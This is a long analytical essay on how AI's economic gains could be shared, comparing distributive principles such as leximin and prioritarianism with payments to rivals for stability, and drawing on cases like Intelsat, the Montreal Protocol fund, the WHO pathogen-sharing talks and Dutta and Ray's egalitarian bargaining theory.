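The difference principle allows inequality that benefits the worst off. Suppose a tax on AI profits pays for transfers to the poor. Raising the rate from zero helps the poorest at first, but a rate near 100% would leave little reason to invest and so little profit to tax. Under the difference principle, the right rate is the one in between at which the poorest are best off, and investors keep whatever is left. Rawls intended the principle for a single society. Charles Beitz and Simon Caney have argued for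 applying it to the whole world, while other philosophers favour weaker global standards.

Leximin is a stricter version of the same idea. It compares two arrangements by the worst-off person in each. If those two people are equally badly off, it compares the second worst off, then the third, and so on until two differ. So it still ranks the options when nothing more can be done for the worst-off person.

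Prioritarianism counts everyone's gains, but counts them for more the worse off the person is. One simple version ranks arrangements by the sum

W = log w₁ + log w₂ + … + log wₙ

where w₁ is the first person's standard of living, w₂ the second person's, and so on. Under this formula, a small gain to someone on $2 a day counts three times as much as the same gain to someone on $6. Other formulas give more or less extra weight to the poor. Strictly speaking, prioritarians apply the weights to how well a person's life is going, for which income is only a stand-in.

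A sufficiency rule aims to bring everyone up to a guaranteed minimum, such as a poverty line or the cost of a minimally decent life. Under this rule, people above the minimum have no further claim, however rich others become.

To see how the rules differ, suppose a fund could help two people, a farm labourer on $2 a day and a shop worker on $6. The labourer has no electricity or phone, which makes helping her expensive, so spending the whole fund on her would raise her standard of living by only $1. Spending it all on the shop worker, who has both, would raise hers by $3. The fund can also split the money between them in any proportion. The numbers are invented, apart from the two poverty lines.

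| Rule | Labourer ends up with | Shop worker ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Difference principle or leximin | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Prioritarian formula | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| Guaranteed minimum of $3 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Guaranteed minimum of $8.30 | $2.23 | $8.30 |

In the last row, the fund cannot get the labourer anywhere near $8.30, so if it wants as many people as possible to reach the minimum, it must help the shop worker first and spend what remains on the labourer. When money is short, a high minimum can divert help from the poorest to those just below the line, even though it may look more generous to the poor. The fund could avoid this by helping the poorest first, but then it would be following leximin until they reached the minimum.

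If the fund were much larger, the shop worker would start to receive something under leximin once the labourer had caught up with her at $6. With a minimum of $3, she would never receive anything, even if AI made its owners a thousand times richer. The prioritarian formula gives her a share from the start, but only because a dollar does so much more for her than for the labourer. If a dollar did as much for each of them, the prioritarian formula and leximin would both give the labourer everything until she caught up.

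Giving a chatbot to someone with a smartphone costs a company very little, but someone without electricity needs a power supply first. A prioritarian might therefore begin a global scheme with free AI services for people on middle incomes, while a follower of leximin would begin with power lines or cash.

### Choosing without knowing your place

Rawls defended his principles with a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who in that society they will turn out to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that they therefore cannot favour themselves or use a stronger bargaining position, which Rawls called threat advantage. Rawls thought they would protect the worst off, but the economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever made people best off on average, since that would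 give each of them the best prospects.

Gabriel applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He considers a strong version in which an AI system would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned with human values.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five online studies of how people choose to distribute an AI assistant's help. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant harvested trees for a bonus of up to £1.50, in a group of four whose fields ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were computer programs, although in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Each participant chose a rule for the assistant, which would either help the players with the worst fields or collect as many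 trees as possible by helping those with the best. Some participants chose before learning which field was theirs and others chose afterwards.

In four of the five studies, participants behind the veil were more likely to choose the rule that helped the worst placed. In the two largest, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high as those of people who knew their position. The remaining study, in which participants saw charts of the outcomes but the rules were labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", found no significant difference. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need a description in words to prompt moral reasoning. The wording in the other four studies, which mentioned players who were "most disadvantaged", may also have nudged people towards helping them.

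The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst placed now stood to lose by that choice. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to it, compared with 30% of the others. However, the extra round was hypothetical, so those who kept to their choice did not actually lose anything.

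Participants' explanations also suggest that they cared about fairness and were not just insuring themselves against getting a bad field. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for about half the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for less than a tenth. But they gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that choice fair.

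The experiments show that not knowing one's position makes people in Britain more willing to help those at the bottom, at least when the stakes are small. But they provide little evidence about how to share AI's gains across the world. No player was hungry or owned the assistant, and none could wreck another player's field or refuse to take part. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing what happens when one party owns the AI. They also told PsyPost that they would like to see whether the result holds across a wide range of regions and cultures (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023).

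Participants also had only two rules to choose from, and neither was a weighted rule or a guaranteed minimum. Weidinger and colleagues call the rule of helping the worst placed "prioritarian", but it is closer to the difference principle because its goal is to raise the lowest harvest.

People may prefer a compromise. In an earlier experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, groups had to agree on a rule for dividing income before they knew which income class they would be in. They favoured maximising overall income while guaranteeing a floor for the worst off, as Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) report in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*. Rawls regarded such a rule as the strongest rival to the difference principle, according to Otsuka (2025) in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. For AI, such a rule would let the leading companies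 and countries grow as fast as they could, provided they paid for the floor.

### When a race could destroy the gains

The most serious objection to sharing with the worst off is that a fair share is worth nothing if a race or a war destroys the gains. In the main case of Gan's model, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 25% if the labs race and 88% if they split the prize. A poor country with a claim to 10 units of the gains would get 2.5 on average in a race. If paying the labs to hold back reduced its claim to 3 units, it would get 2.6 on average, so it would be slightly better off giving up most of its share to the labs endangering it.

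Someone who believes in fairness can accept the arithmetic and still deny that the racers have any right to the money, because preventing a catastrophe and sharing the gains are separate duties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish the claim to benefit from any claim to have the risks controlled, and think both are probably sound. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities as a separate part of its scheme, alongside redistribution and help with technology. A family that pays a ransom may be doing the right thing, but the kidnapper has no claim to the money. If anything, the racers may owe compensation to the people they endanger.

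In the earlier example with two claimants, the leader could buy off the rival for anything between 20 and 45. If the payment is a safety expense, the leader should pay as little above 20 as it can and stop once the danger has passed. Everyone else still has claims on the remaining 80 or so of the 100, and the leader cannot answer them by saying that it has already shared.

Under this reply, the poor country keeps its claim but may not get the money. If there is not enough for both purposes, separating the duties does not settle which comes first. Those who rely on beneficence cannot separate the duties, because they believe in doing whatever good they can at an acceptable sacrifice. If a dollar paid to a prosperous rival would save more lives than a dollar spent on food, their argument favours paying the rival.

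The conflict is less severe if the gains are very large. If AI and chip companies were worth the $30 trillion Amodei has suggested, the $310 billion a year needed to end extreme poverty would be about 1% of their value. A leader that could afford to buy off a rival could probably afford to end extreme poverty too.

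## The case that one scheme can serve both aims

Some people expect the conflict between paying rivals and helping the poor to fade as AI's gains grow, for two reasons. A vastly richer world could satisfy everyone able to disrupt the peace and everyone in need, with most of the gains left over. A single broad distribution of shares in the leader's AI company could also serve both aims, since it would give rivals less reason to sabotage the company and give poor countries an income. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who argue from fairness, also count the size of the possible gains as a reason to consider coordinated global action.

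### Three criteria for dividing a bonanza

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume that AI will far surpass human minds this century and ask what governments should then aim for. They consider in which direction the prospect of such AI should shift people's priorities, whatever those are today, without defending a particular theory of justice. They deal first with efficiency, which includes avoiding a reckless race, and then propose three criteria for allocating the gains.

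Universal benefit means that everybody alive when superintelligence arrives gets a share, as compensation for risk. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If AI developers risk killing everyone, she shares that risk without having agreed to it, so she should also share the benefits if things go well. Nobody could compensate her after a catastrophe, so she has to be compensated for the risk itself. This is not one of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments, and it applies even to people who are neither poor nor powerful.

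Epsilon-magnanimity takes its name from the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small number. Some aims, such as basic incomes for all and better treatment of animals, have a limited cost, and hardly anyone objects to them except for that cost. A government that cared only slightly about animals might allow factory farming while the country was poor and end it once the cost of doing so was trivial. When the economy is large enough, a minute fraction of it will pay for many such aims in full. How generous the rich are then matters less than whether they are generous at all. An extremely rich state might end poverty everywhere by giving away 0.1% of its output.

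Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the scale with a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every person. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that would cost about $300 trillion a year. For 5% of world output to cover this, the world economy would have to produce about $6 quadrillion a year, 50 to 75 times as much as in 2017. Reaching that level would take about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace six doublings would take two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that after human-level machine intelligence arrives, the economy could double every year, or even every month.

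Continuity means avoiding an unnecessarily large concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power. If AI replaces most labour, income will shift to people who own capital, and one lucky bet could make an obscure company richer and more powerful than whole countries. Anyone who expects to lose from such changes has reason to want continuity. So does anyone who wants order and working institutions, without which nobody could rely on a safety net agreed in advance.

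Of the three criteria, only magnanimity directly addresses need. Continuity mostly protects those who already have wealth and power, including a rival state that would resist losing its rank. It also counts against letting one company own everything. Universal benefit favours neither the needy nor the powerful, because the girl in Azerbaijan and a billionaire in California face the same risk of death. A scheme that met all three criteria would make the poorest people comfortable, but they might still be the poorest.

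Bostrom and colleagues also compare redistribution to insurance. Nobody is sure who will build superintelligence, and most people would prefer a certain, moderate share to a small chance of an enormous one, so even selfish actors have reason to agree in advance to pool some of the gains. This is Rawls's veil of ignorance with real rather than hypothetical uncertainty. But the selfish version of the argument covers only those with some chance of winning. A leader and a laggard might insure each other, but neither gains anything by insuring a farm labourer in Malawi. The argument also weakens as the likely winners become known, since people who expect to win don't want to pool their gains.

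The argument from abundance depends on somebody being at least slightly generous. Ending extreme poverty would take $310 billion a year, less than 0.3% of what the world produces, yet rich countries have not paid it. They might if the world economy were fifty times larger, since the cost would be a far smaller fraction of it, but growth alone would not make them. Bostrom and colleagues therefore want a guaranteed minimum, which somebody would have to negotiate while the outcome was still in doubt.

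### Letting everyone buy shares

One way to settle claims early is to sell them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a company that sells shares worldwide and develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any work people do. The company operates under the laws of a host country, which is the United States in Bostrom's main example. There could also be several such companies, which would be close to the present situation.

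In Bostrom's illustration, every share gives its owner part of the profits, but a share can carry one, ten or a thousand votes. Anyone in the world could buy the one-vote shares. The others might go only to citizens of countries that had accepted a framework for responsible AI, with the thousand-vote shares reserved for founders and other key parties. Rival governments and their citizens could invest too, perhaps up to 20% of the company per country.

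Bostrom expects share ownership to calm people who could otherwise cause trouble. A Chinese official or businessman who owned shares would lose money if someone sabotaged the company's data centres. American investors would resist an attempt by their own government to seize the company. In Stafford and Trager's model, promised payments fail because the leader will stop paying once it is far enough ahead. Shares have an advantage over such promises because a shareholder owns part of the company, and the law already protects that kind of property.

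The leader's own government makes and enforces that law, so Bostrom suggests further protection. The United States could pledge not to nationalise the company, and the company could put data centres in several countries. Foreign governments could also hold cryptographic keys and send regular signals to the American data centres, which would shut down if too few governments sent them. That would give foreign shareholders some leverage over the United States.

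Even so, Bostrom doesn't expect share ownership to end the race. A state that fears depending on American AI will want its own, however many shares it holds. He thinks wide ownership might make rival programmes somewhat smaller or less urgent, but could lead a rival to stop only in special circumstances, such as if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing might kill everyone.

### Who would hold the shares

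Most of the shares would go to people who are already rich. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and in the United States the top 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares. Bostrom measures the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He puts it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If the US government owned the company on behalf of its citizens in equal stakes, the coefficient would be 0.96, because the other 95.8% of humanity would own nothing. By this measure, open investment is slightly more equal than nationalisation.

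The comparison is of little use to the worst off, who would own practically nothing in either case. A labourer on $2 a day has no savings to invest, and so would earn nothing from shares even if their price rose a hundredfold.

Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks which realistic alternative would give them more. Their governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them. But many of the governments are already in debt, and the tax on an American company's profits would go mainly to the United States. Competition might do more for the poor, since companies competing for customers would have to pass on some of their profits as lower prices.

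In a discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* on the forum LessWrong, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the plan would legitimise huge windfalls for founders and early investors who, in Dai's view, had made a catastrophe more likely. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. By the time of the discussion, Anthropic was planning to raise money at a valuation of $170 billion.

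Bostrom replied that these people had invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their returns afterwards. Governments could still tax the largest fortunes more, for instance by taking another 10% of gains above $1 trillion. The plan therefore relies mostly on taxation to help the poor, but it also restricts taxation, because investors need a promise that no government will impose special punitive taxes. A stronger promise reassures a rival more but leaves less for redistribution.

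Another commenter thought that foreign governments could not trust any American guarantee under President Trump. Bostrom pointed out that foreigners still want American assets, and that the yield on 30-year US government bonds was not especially high by historical standards. Bond yields mostly show that investors expect the government to repay its debts. They are weaker evidence that the government would let a Chinese state fund keep a fifth of the company that built the world's most powerful technology, especially since it can already block foreign purchases of significant minority stakes in sensitive companies.

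Another criticism was that the owners of the most valuable company in history might be able to prevent any later reform, and that the ability to buy shares is a poor test of fitness to control such a technology. Bostrom answered related worries by saying that the company and the host government would both have to approve any dangerous step, so each could stop the other. But a citizen of a poor country who owned no shares would have no vote in either.

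### Stakes for governments

Governments could also own the developer jointly, as they once owned a satellite network. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat to build a global system for telephone calls and television. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that each member invested money and had votes in proportion to its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Important decisions also required the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes, so the United States needed some European backing. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American voting share at 40%.

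Intelsat is some evidence that one scheme can serve several aims. The United States could have built the satellite system alone, and European governments dropped the idea of threatening to build a rival because they lacked the technology. The United States chose to share mainly to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did. Intelsat's rules against price discrimination benefited those countries, because when competition in rich countries forced it to cut its prices, it had to cut them in poor countries as well.

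The history also shows how much such generosity depended on its motive. The founding members negotiated among themselves and assumed that developing countries would accept the terms. The Soviet Union set up its own, much smaller system. After the Cold War, the United States cared less about winning support in poor countries, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative proposal that the author calls work in progress, would apply the model to AGI. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project and would own it in the following proportions:

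| Owner | Share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | It dominates AI and would probably not accept less |
| Eight other founding members | 15% | They already share intelligence with the United States or are essential to making chips |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | They do not train frontier models without permission or attack members |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | They buy their stakes |

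Votes would follow ownership, except that companies and individuals would have none. The United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Since the nine founders would together own 67%, they would never need anyone else's vote.

The 10% for countries in good standing is the part that best serves both aims. The author wants it to discourage outsiders from stealing models or racing, and also says it is fairer and would improve people's lives. These countries would also get cheap, restricted access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A poor country that could not steal models or race anyway would still qualify by not doing so.

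Half of the 10% would go to countries in equal amounts, so Tuvalu would get as much as India from that half. The other half would go to countries in proportion to their population. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year, the half based on population would come to about $6 a person. To give everyone the $1.05 a day that the extreme poor lack on average, the project would have to earn about $63 trillion a year, over half of what the world economy now produces, and governments would have to pass on all the money. So this provision could end extreme poverty, but only if the gains are vast.

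The other shares have much more to do with power. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would be founders because the chip industry depends on them, and the proposal lists a refusal to supply chipmaking equipment among the threats that might persuade the United States to negotiate. Taiwan is also essential to that industry, but the author leaves it out of the founders to make China more likely to join. Forethought acknowledges that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's people, but suggests that it may be the only feasible way to get any real international control.

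### The fund that brought India and China into the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is a working example of a mixed scheme. Its members agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosols. India and China did not sign. They used very few CFCs per person, but together they had more than a third of the world's population, and both expected many more households to buy refrigerators. If those refrigerators had used CFCs, they could have undone much of the members' progress. The two governments argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the substitutes.

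In London in 1990, the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. They promised $160 million for the first three years, and up to $80 million more if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

India and China's leverage helped create the fund, but a country did not need leverage to use it. A developing country was eligible if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. Nearly all met that condition, including dozens whose refusal to join would have made no measurable difference to the ozone layer. Developing countries also have half the seats on the fund's executive committee, and if the committee votes, a decision needs a majority of each half.

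Low CFC consumption is only a rough sign of poverty, and it determined which countries could apply, not how much they got. The fund pays the extra cost of giving up the chemicals, so most of the money went to countries with large industries that made or used them. China has received more than $1 billion, the most of any country. A small African country might receive enough to run an ozone office and train refrigerator technicians. It is hard to say how much of China's share reflects its bargaining power, because the factories that made it a threat to the treaty also made giving up CFCs expensive.

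The fund shows that a government can use its leverage to win something for countries that have no leverage. But the ozone problem was unusually easy to solve with money. The fund has spent a few billion dollars over more than thirty years, and a country that gave up CFCs could still have as many refrigerators as it wanted. A state that gave up its frontier AI programme would lose military and economic power that it might not be able to replace.

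### Flu samples in return for vaccines

In early 2007, the Indonesian government stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO). The virus had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. Companies used such samples to develop vaccines that most Indonesians could not expect to receive, and an Australian company had already made a trial vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Without the samples, every country was more likely to miss a dangerous new form of the virus.

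The dispute led to four years of negotiations and, in 2011, to WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A vaccine maker that wants samples from WHO's laboratory network must sign a contract and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic or reserving that much at an affordable price. Together, companies that use the network also contribute about $28 million a year. WHO is to distribute the vaccine according to public health risk and need, so Indonesia did not gain priority over other countries. The commitments remain in force even though Indonesia is no longer withholding samples.

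The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted in May 2025, would extend this arrangement to other pathogens. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to a target of 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing. They would donate at least 10% of production and sell the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices. WHO would again distribute these products by risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

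None of this can take effect until governments complete an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing. They missed their May 2026 deadline and gave themselves another year (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). Both the African countries and the European Union have proposed systems with legally binding contracts. The dispute is over whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum requirements, leaving WHO to negotiate the details with each manufacturer. More than 80 countries, many of them African, had already proposed draft texts in December 2025.

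When talks resumed in September, nearly every regional group that spoke raised the issue of contracts, according to Cullinan's *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026). Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that the round ended without consensus, although delegates saw their positions moving closer. They had not even agreed on how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential, including whether the definition should cover influenza. After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments now aim to finish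 in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

Developing countries may have less to bargain with than Indonesia seemed to have in 2007. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that withholding pathogens gives no reliable leverage, because a company can often get the same pathogen elsewhere. It may also be impractical to prove which sample or genetic sequence a company used. In January 2020, scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus online, and companies began designing vaccines from it within days.

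Love would instead make benefit sharing a condition for authorising and selling the products, since governments have firmer control over that. This would probably be easier to enforce. But a company can much more easily afford to lose sales in a small, poor country than in the United States or Europe, so the poor would depend on rich governments to impose the condition for them.

### When vast gains are not enough

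The ozone fund and the flu framework left the balance of power between countries much as it was. In AI, that balance may be what a rival cares about most. Bostrom notes that many actors have positional preferences, meaning they care how much they have compared with others, and growth can't satisfy everyone who wants to be ahead. If the leader and the rival each insist on at least half of the gains, nothing is left for the poor, however large the gains are. States also have a security reason to care about their share, because a large enough gap in wealth would probably become a gap in military strength.

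Threats can also use up the gains when everyone just wants to be richer. In the earlier example, the rival would not accept less than 20 out of gains of 100. If that minimum stayed at 20, it would hardly matter once the gains had grown to 10,000. But the rival's threat payoff comes from building valuable AI of its own, so it would probably grow too, perhaps to 2,000. One such rival would still leave 8,000 for everyone else, but five, each able to secure 2,000 by refusing to cooperate, would together demand all 10,000, leaving nothing for the leader or the poor.

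Timing is another difficulty. In Bostrom's most extreme scenario, a single investor with 1,000 galaxies could give every living person ten solar systems by donating 0.1% of them. He doubts that this would reassure a government deciding whether to race, and thinks shares it can own now would do more. People who are hungry also need help now. The two aims therefore compete most before the boom, when the race is undecided and there is least to share.

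## How a sharing scheme's design changes with its rationale

A government that set up a sharing fund today, before any boom, would have to decide whom to pay, in what form and on what terms. Its choices would depend on whether it wanted to keep the peace or to be fair. The table shows the two pure cases, although a real fund would probably mix them, as the ozone fund did.

| Design choice | Sharing for stability | Sharing for fairness |
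|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Those able to race, sabotage or rebel | Everyone with a moral claim, starting with the worst off |
| What determines the shares | What each claimant could secure by refusing to cooperate | Need, or another moral claim |
| What the fund gives | Whatever buys restraint, such as technology, security guarantees or a stake in the leading company | Whatever improves lives most, such as cash, electricity or medical advice by phone |
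| Conditions | Restraint that others can check | Safe use, and proof that the benefits reach people |
| Timing | Before anyone has an unbeatable lead, and for as long as the recipient could do harm | As soon as there are gains to share, and for as long as people have a claim |
| Whether payment can stop | Yes, if the recipient cheats | Only with long notice, or once the claim has ended |
| Who governs | The leader and those whose refusal would wreck the scheme | Representatives of everyone with a claim |
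| What counts as success | No race, sabotage or revolt | Better lives for the worst off |

### Technology, conditions and control

The two rationales clash most over advanced technology. A poor country that wants control of its own AI may ask for help building a frontier model, and a donor who values self-determination may want to agree. But that help would add another competitor to the race. In the cases Gan calculates, adding labs raises the total risk, either because more competitors make every lab race harder or because each new lab brings its own dangers. Dennis and colleagues warn that shared technology can also bring a laggard close enough to the leader to tempt it into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Stafford and Trager's technology deals avoid this because the laggard gives up its own research in return.

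Complete openness might be safer than partial sharing. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so the contest for the prize would disappear. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear the full danger of its own speed. The labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone imposing one. Researchers in poor countries could read the discoveries too, though few have the computers to use them. In practice, labs publish late and withhold some findings, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

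Some gifts suit both rationales. The United States shares tracking data on objects in space with other governments, including China's, because a satellite collision would hurt everyone. Dennis and colleagues offer this as a precedent for sharing defensive AI tools. But a security guarantee may be worth a great deal to Taiwan and nothing to a hungry family in a country that faces no threat of invasion.

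A donor that pays for restraint must be able to stop paying if the recipient cheats. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that arranges for AI labs to share computing power and data. It charges them a fee that covers the added risk of catastrophe from the resulting faster progress. A lab that secretly bypasses the intermediary may be excluded from future deals, and in the paper's model this threat is enough to prevent cheating. The threat would work less well on a lab close to a decisive lead, which would have few future deals to lose. The paper itself concludes that the intermediary must start before progress becomes too rapid.

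Under the fairness rationale, stopping payment often hurts the wrong people, because a poor country's farmers are still poor after its government steals a model. Conditions can do harm even when the donor keeps its word. Dennis and colleagues give the example of the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism. Many of its projects brought green technology to developing countries under restrictive intellectual property clauses that made the technology hard to adapt.

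A fair scheme can still have conditions. Adan and colleagues want fair access for the countries now excluded from AI's benefits, but they would share those benefits only under safe conditions, and they set out what countries need to have in place first. Such conditions apply to a country because of what it could do with the technology, but they don't give any country a larger share for being dangerous.

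The two kinds of fund also need different information. A household survey can show roughly how poor a region is and whether it is less poor a few years later. No similar survey can measure a rival's threat payoff, because the rival knows more about its own AI programme than the leader does and gains by making it sound stronger. If the leader pays and no race follows, it still can't tell whether the rival would have raced without the money or would have accepted half as much.

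### Four claims on one fund

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader has put 100 into a fund and four groups of equal size have an interest in it. R is a rival state with its own AI programme, S is a state that supplies equipment to chip factories, W is a group of workers whose jobs AI has taken, and P is a poor region with no leverage. R, S, W and P already hold 50, 40, 30 and 5, and could secure a further 40, 20, 10 and 0 by refusing to cooperate.

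| | R | S | W | P | Leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing holdings | 50 | 40 | 30 | 5 | |
| Threat payoff, on top of holdings | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | |
| Payments under the cheapest stable scheme | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Payments under leximin | 6.25 | 16.25 | 26.25 | 51.25 | 0 |
| Payments if threat payoffs come first and need second | 40 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

The cheapest scheme that keeps everyone participating pays each group exactly its threat payoff. It costs 70, so the leader keeps 30. P gets nothing, although it is by far the poorest.

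Leximin, which puts the worst off first, would bring every group up to the same level. The holdings and the fund add up to 225, so each group would end with 56.25. P would get more than half of the fund, and W would get more than it could by refusing. But R and S would do better to refuse, because R would get 6.25 when it could secure 40, and S would get 16.25 when it could secure 20.

The combined scheme pays the threat payoffs first and divides the remaining 30 by need. At that point W has 40 and P still has 5, so P gets the whole 30 and ends with 35. All four groups get at least their threat payoffs, so the scheme meets what economists call a participation constraint. The result is still very unequal, since R, already the richest, receives the largest payment and ends with 90. The leader must also be willing to give up the 30 it could have kept. If it kept half, P would get only 15.

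P might prefer to hold out for the 51.25 it would get under leximin. But if the resulting conflict has probability d of destroying the fund, P can expect only 51.25 × (1 − d), compared with a certain 30 from the combined scheme. The two are equal when d is about 41%. Above that, P itself should want the fund to pay R and S first.

The threshold moves if the assumptions change. Losing the fund would leave P with only 5, and people that poor may not want to gamble. If P judges each outcome by the logarithm of what it ends up with, as in the prioritarian formula, it should switch to the combined scheme at a risk of about 20% instead of 41%. But buying off R and S may not remove all the danger. If the combined scheme still carried a 10% risk of losing the fund, P would get an average of 27 from it instead of 30, and the threshold would rise to about 47%.

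So it is in P's interest to pay R first only if the race is very dangerous. The 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume for a state that races is below all of these thresholds. But the comparison makes leximin look better than it should, because it assumes that R and S accept their small shares whenever the fund survives.

If R expands its AI programme and raises its threat payoff to 50, the combined scheme has to pay R another 10, which comes out of P's share and leaves P with 20. Under the cheapest stable scheme, that 10 would have come from the leader. A leader that has already committed the full 100 loses nothing by conceding more to R, so it has less reason to bargain hard. P therefore needs its own representative in the negotiations.

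P gains when somebody weakens a threat. If another company learned to make S's equipment and S's threat payoff fell to 10, the fund would have 40 left after the threat payoffs. P would catch up with W and the two would share the last 5, so P would receive 37.5 and W 12.5. Better protection of data centres against sabotage could have the same effect. Spending money on that protection might help the poor more than adding the same amount to their share.

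If the threat payoffs came to more than 100, no way of dividing the fund would keep everyone in.

### The most equal division that would hold

The combined scheme is a simple case of the theory in Dutta and Ray's *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints* (1989), which covers groups of any size. Dutta and Ray imagine people who believe in equality but act selfishly. Behind a veil of ignorance, they agree on a rule for dividing what their society produces. Once they know their own positions, any group can leave with whatever it could produce alone. Some group would often leave if the split were equal, so Dutta and Ray look for the most equal division that no group would leave. A group that leaves must follow the same egalitarian rule among its own members, which limits what it can offer them.

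Dutta and Ray use a standard test of equality, under which one division is more equal than another if you can reach it from the other by moving money from richer people to poorer ones. Although this test often fails to rank two divisions, they prove that there is never more than one candidate for the most equal division.

In a large class of cases, those in which a newcomer adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller one within it, there is exactly one such division. A simple procedure finds it by identifying the group that could secure the most per member on its own and giving each member that amount. The procedure then sets that group aside and repeats with what is left.

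In the example, R alone could have 90, its holdings of 50 plus its threat payoff of 40, and no larger group averages as much per member. S comes next with 60, then W with 40, which leaves 35 for P. Subtracting what each already held gives payments of 40 to R, 20 to S, 10 to W and 30 to P, the same as in the combined scheme.

This result depends on counting what people already have. If you apply the procedure to the fund alone, R still gets 40 but S, W and P get 20 each, so W gains 10 at P's expense. In much of game theory, money that players receive before bargaining should not affect how they divide the gains. Dutta and Ray think a rule about equality has to take that money into account, so that if one person's wealth doubles and nobody else's changes, that person pays more towards a shared cost. The founders of an AI fund would face the same choice between dividing AI's gains equally and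 using them to make people's total resources more equal.

The theory also covers groups that work together. Suppose S's equipment would improve R's AI programme, so that together they could secure 80 instead of 60 by refusing. The extra 20 goes to S, the poorer of the two, and P's payment falls from 30 to 10. A leader that had bargained with R and S separately might not anticipate this.

Even the most equal division that nobody has reason to leave can look harsh. In one of Dutta and Ray's examples, three people share the cost of something they all use. They have 1,007, 5 and 2, and under the rule they pay 5, 3 and 1. The poorest pays half of what she has, and the richest about half of one per cent. The richest would still pay only 5 if she had a thousand times as much, because she would do better to buy a smaller version for herself than to pay more.

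In other cases, no stable division is the most equal. Suppose a project needs one particular partner, perhaps the only supplier of a vital machine, and either of two others. Any division that gives the indispensable partner more than half is stable, so there is always a slightly more equal one that is also stable.

Applying the theory to AI raises two further difficulties. The first is that real groups overlap. For example, a displaced worker may live in the rival state. *Constrained Egalitarianism in a Simple Redistributive Model* extends the theory to people who belong to overlapping groups, although it aims at proportionate equality instead of equal amounts. The second difficulty is moral. In Dutta and Ray's examples, people who leave take only what they could produce themselves, but R's 40 might come from sabotage or stolen models, and the procedure would pay R the same amount as if R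 had produced the 40 itself.

### What climate models show about fair shares

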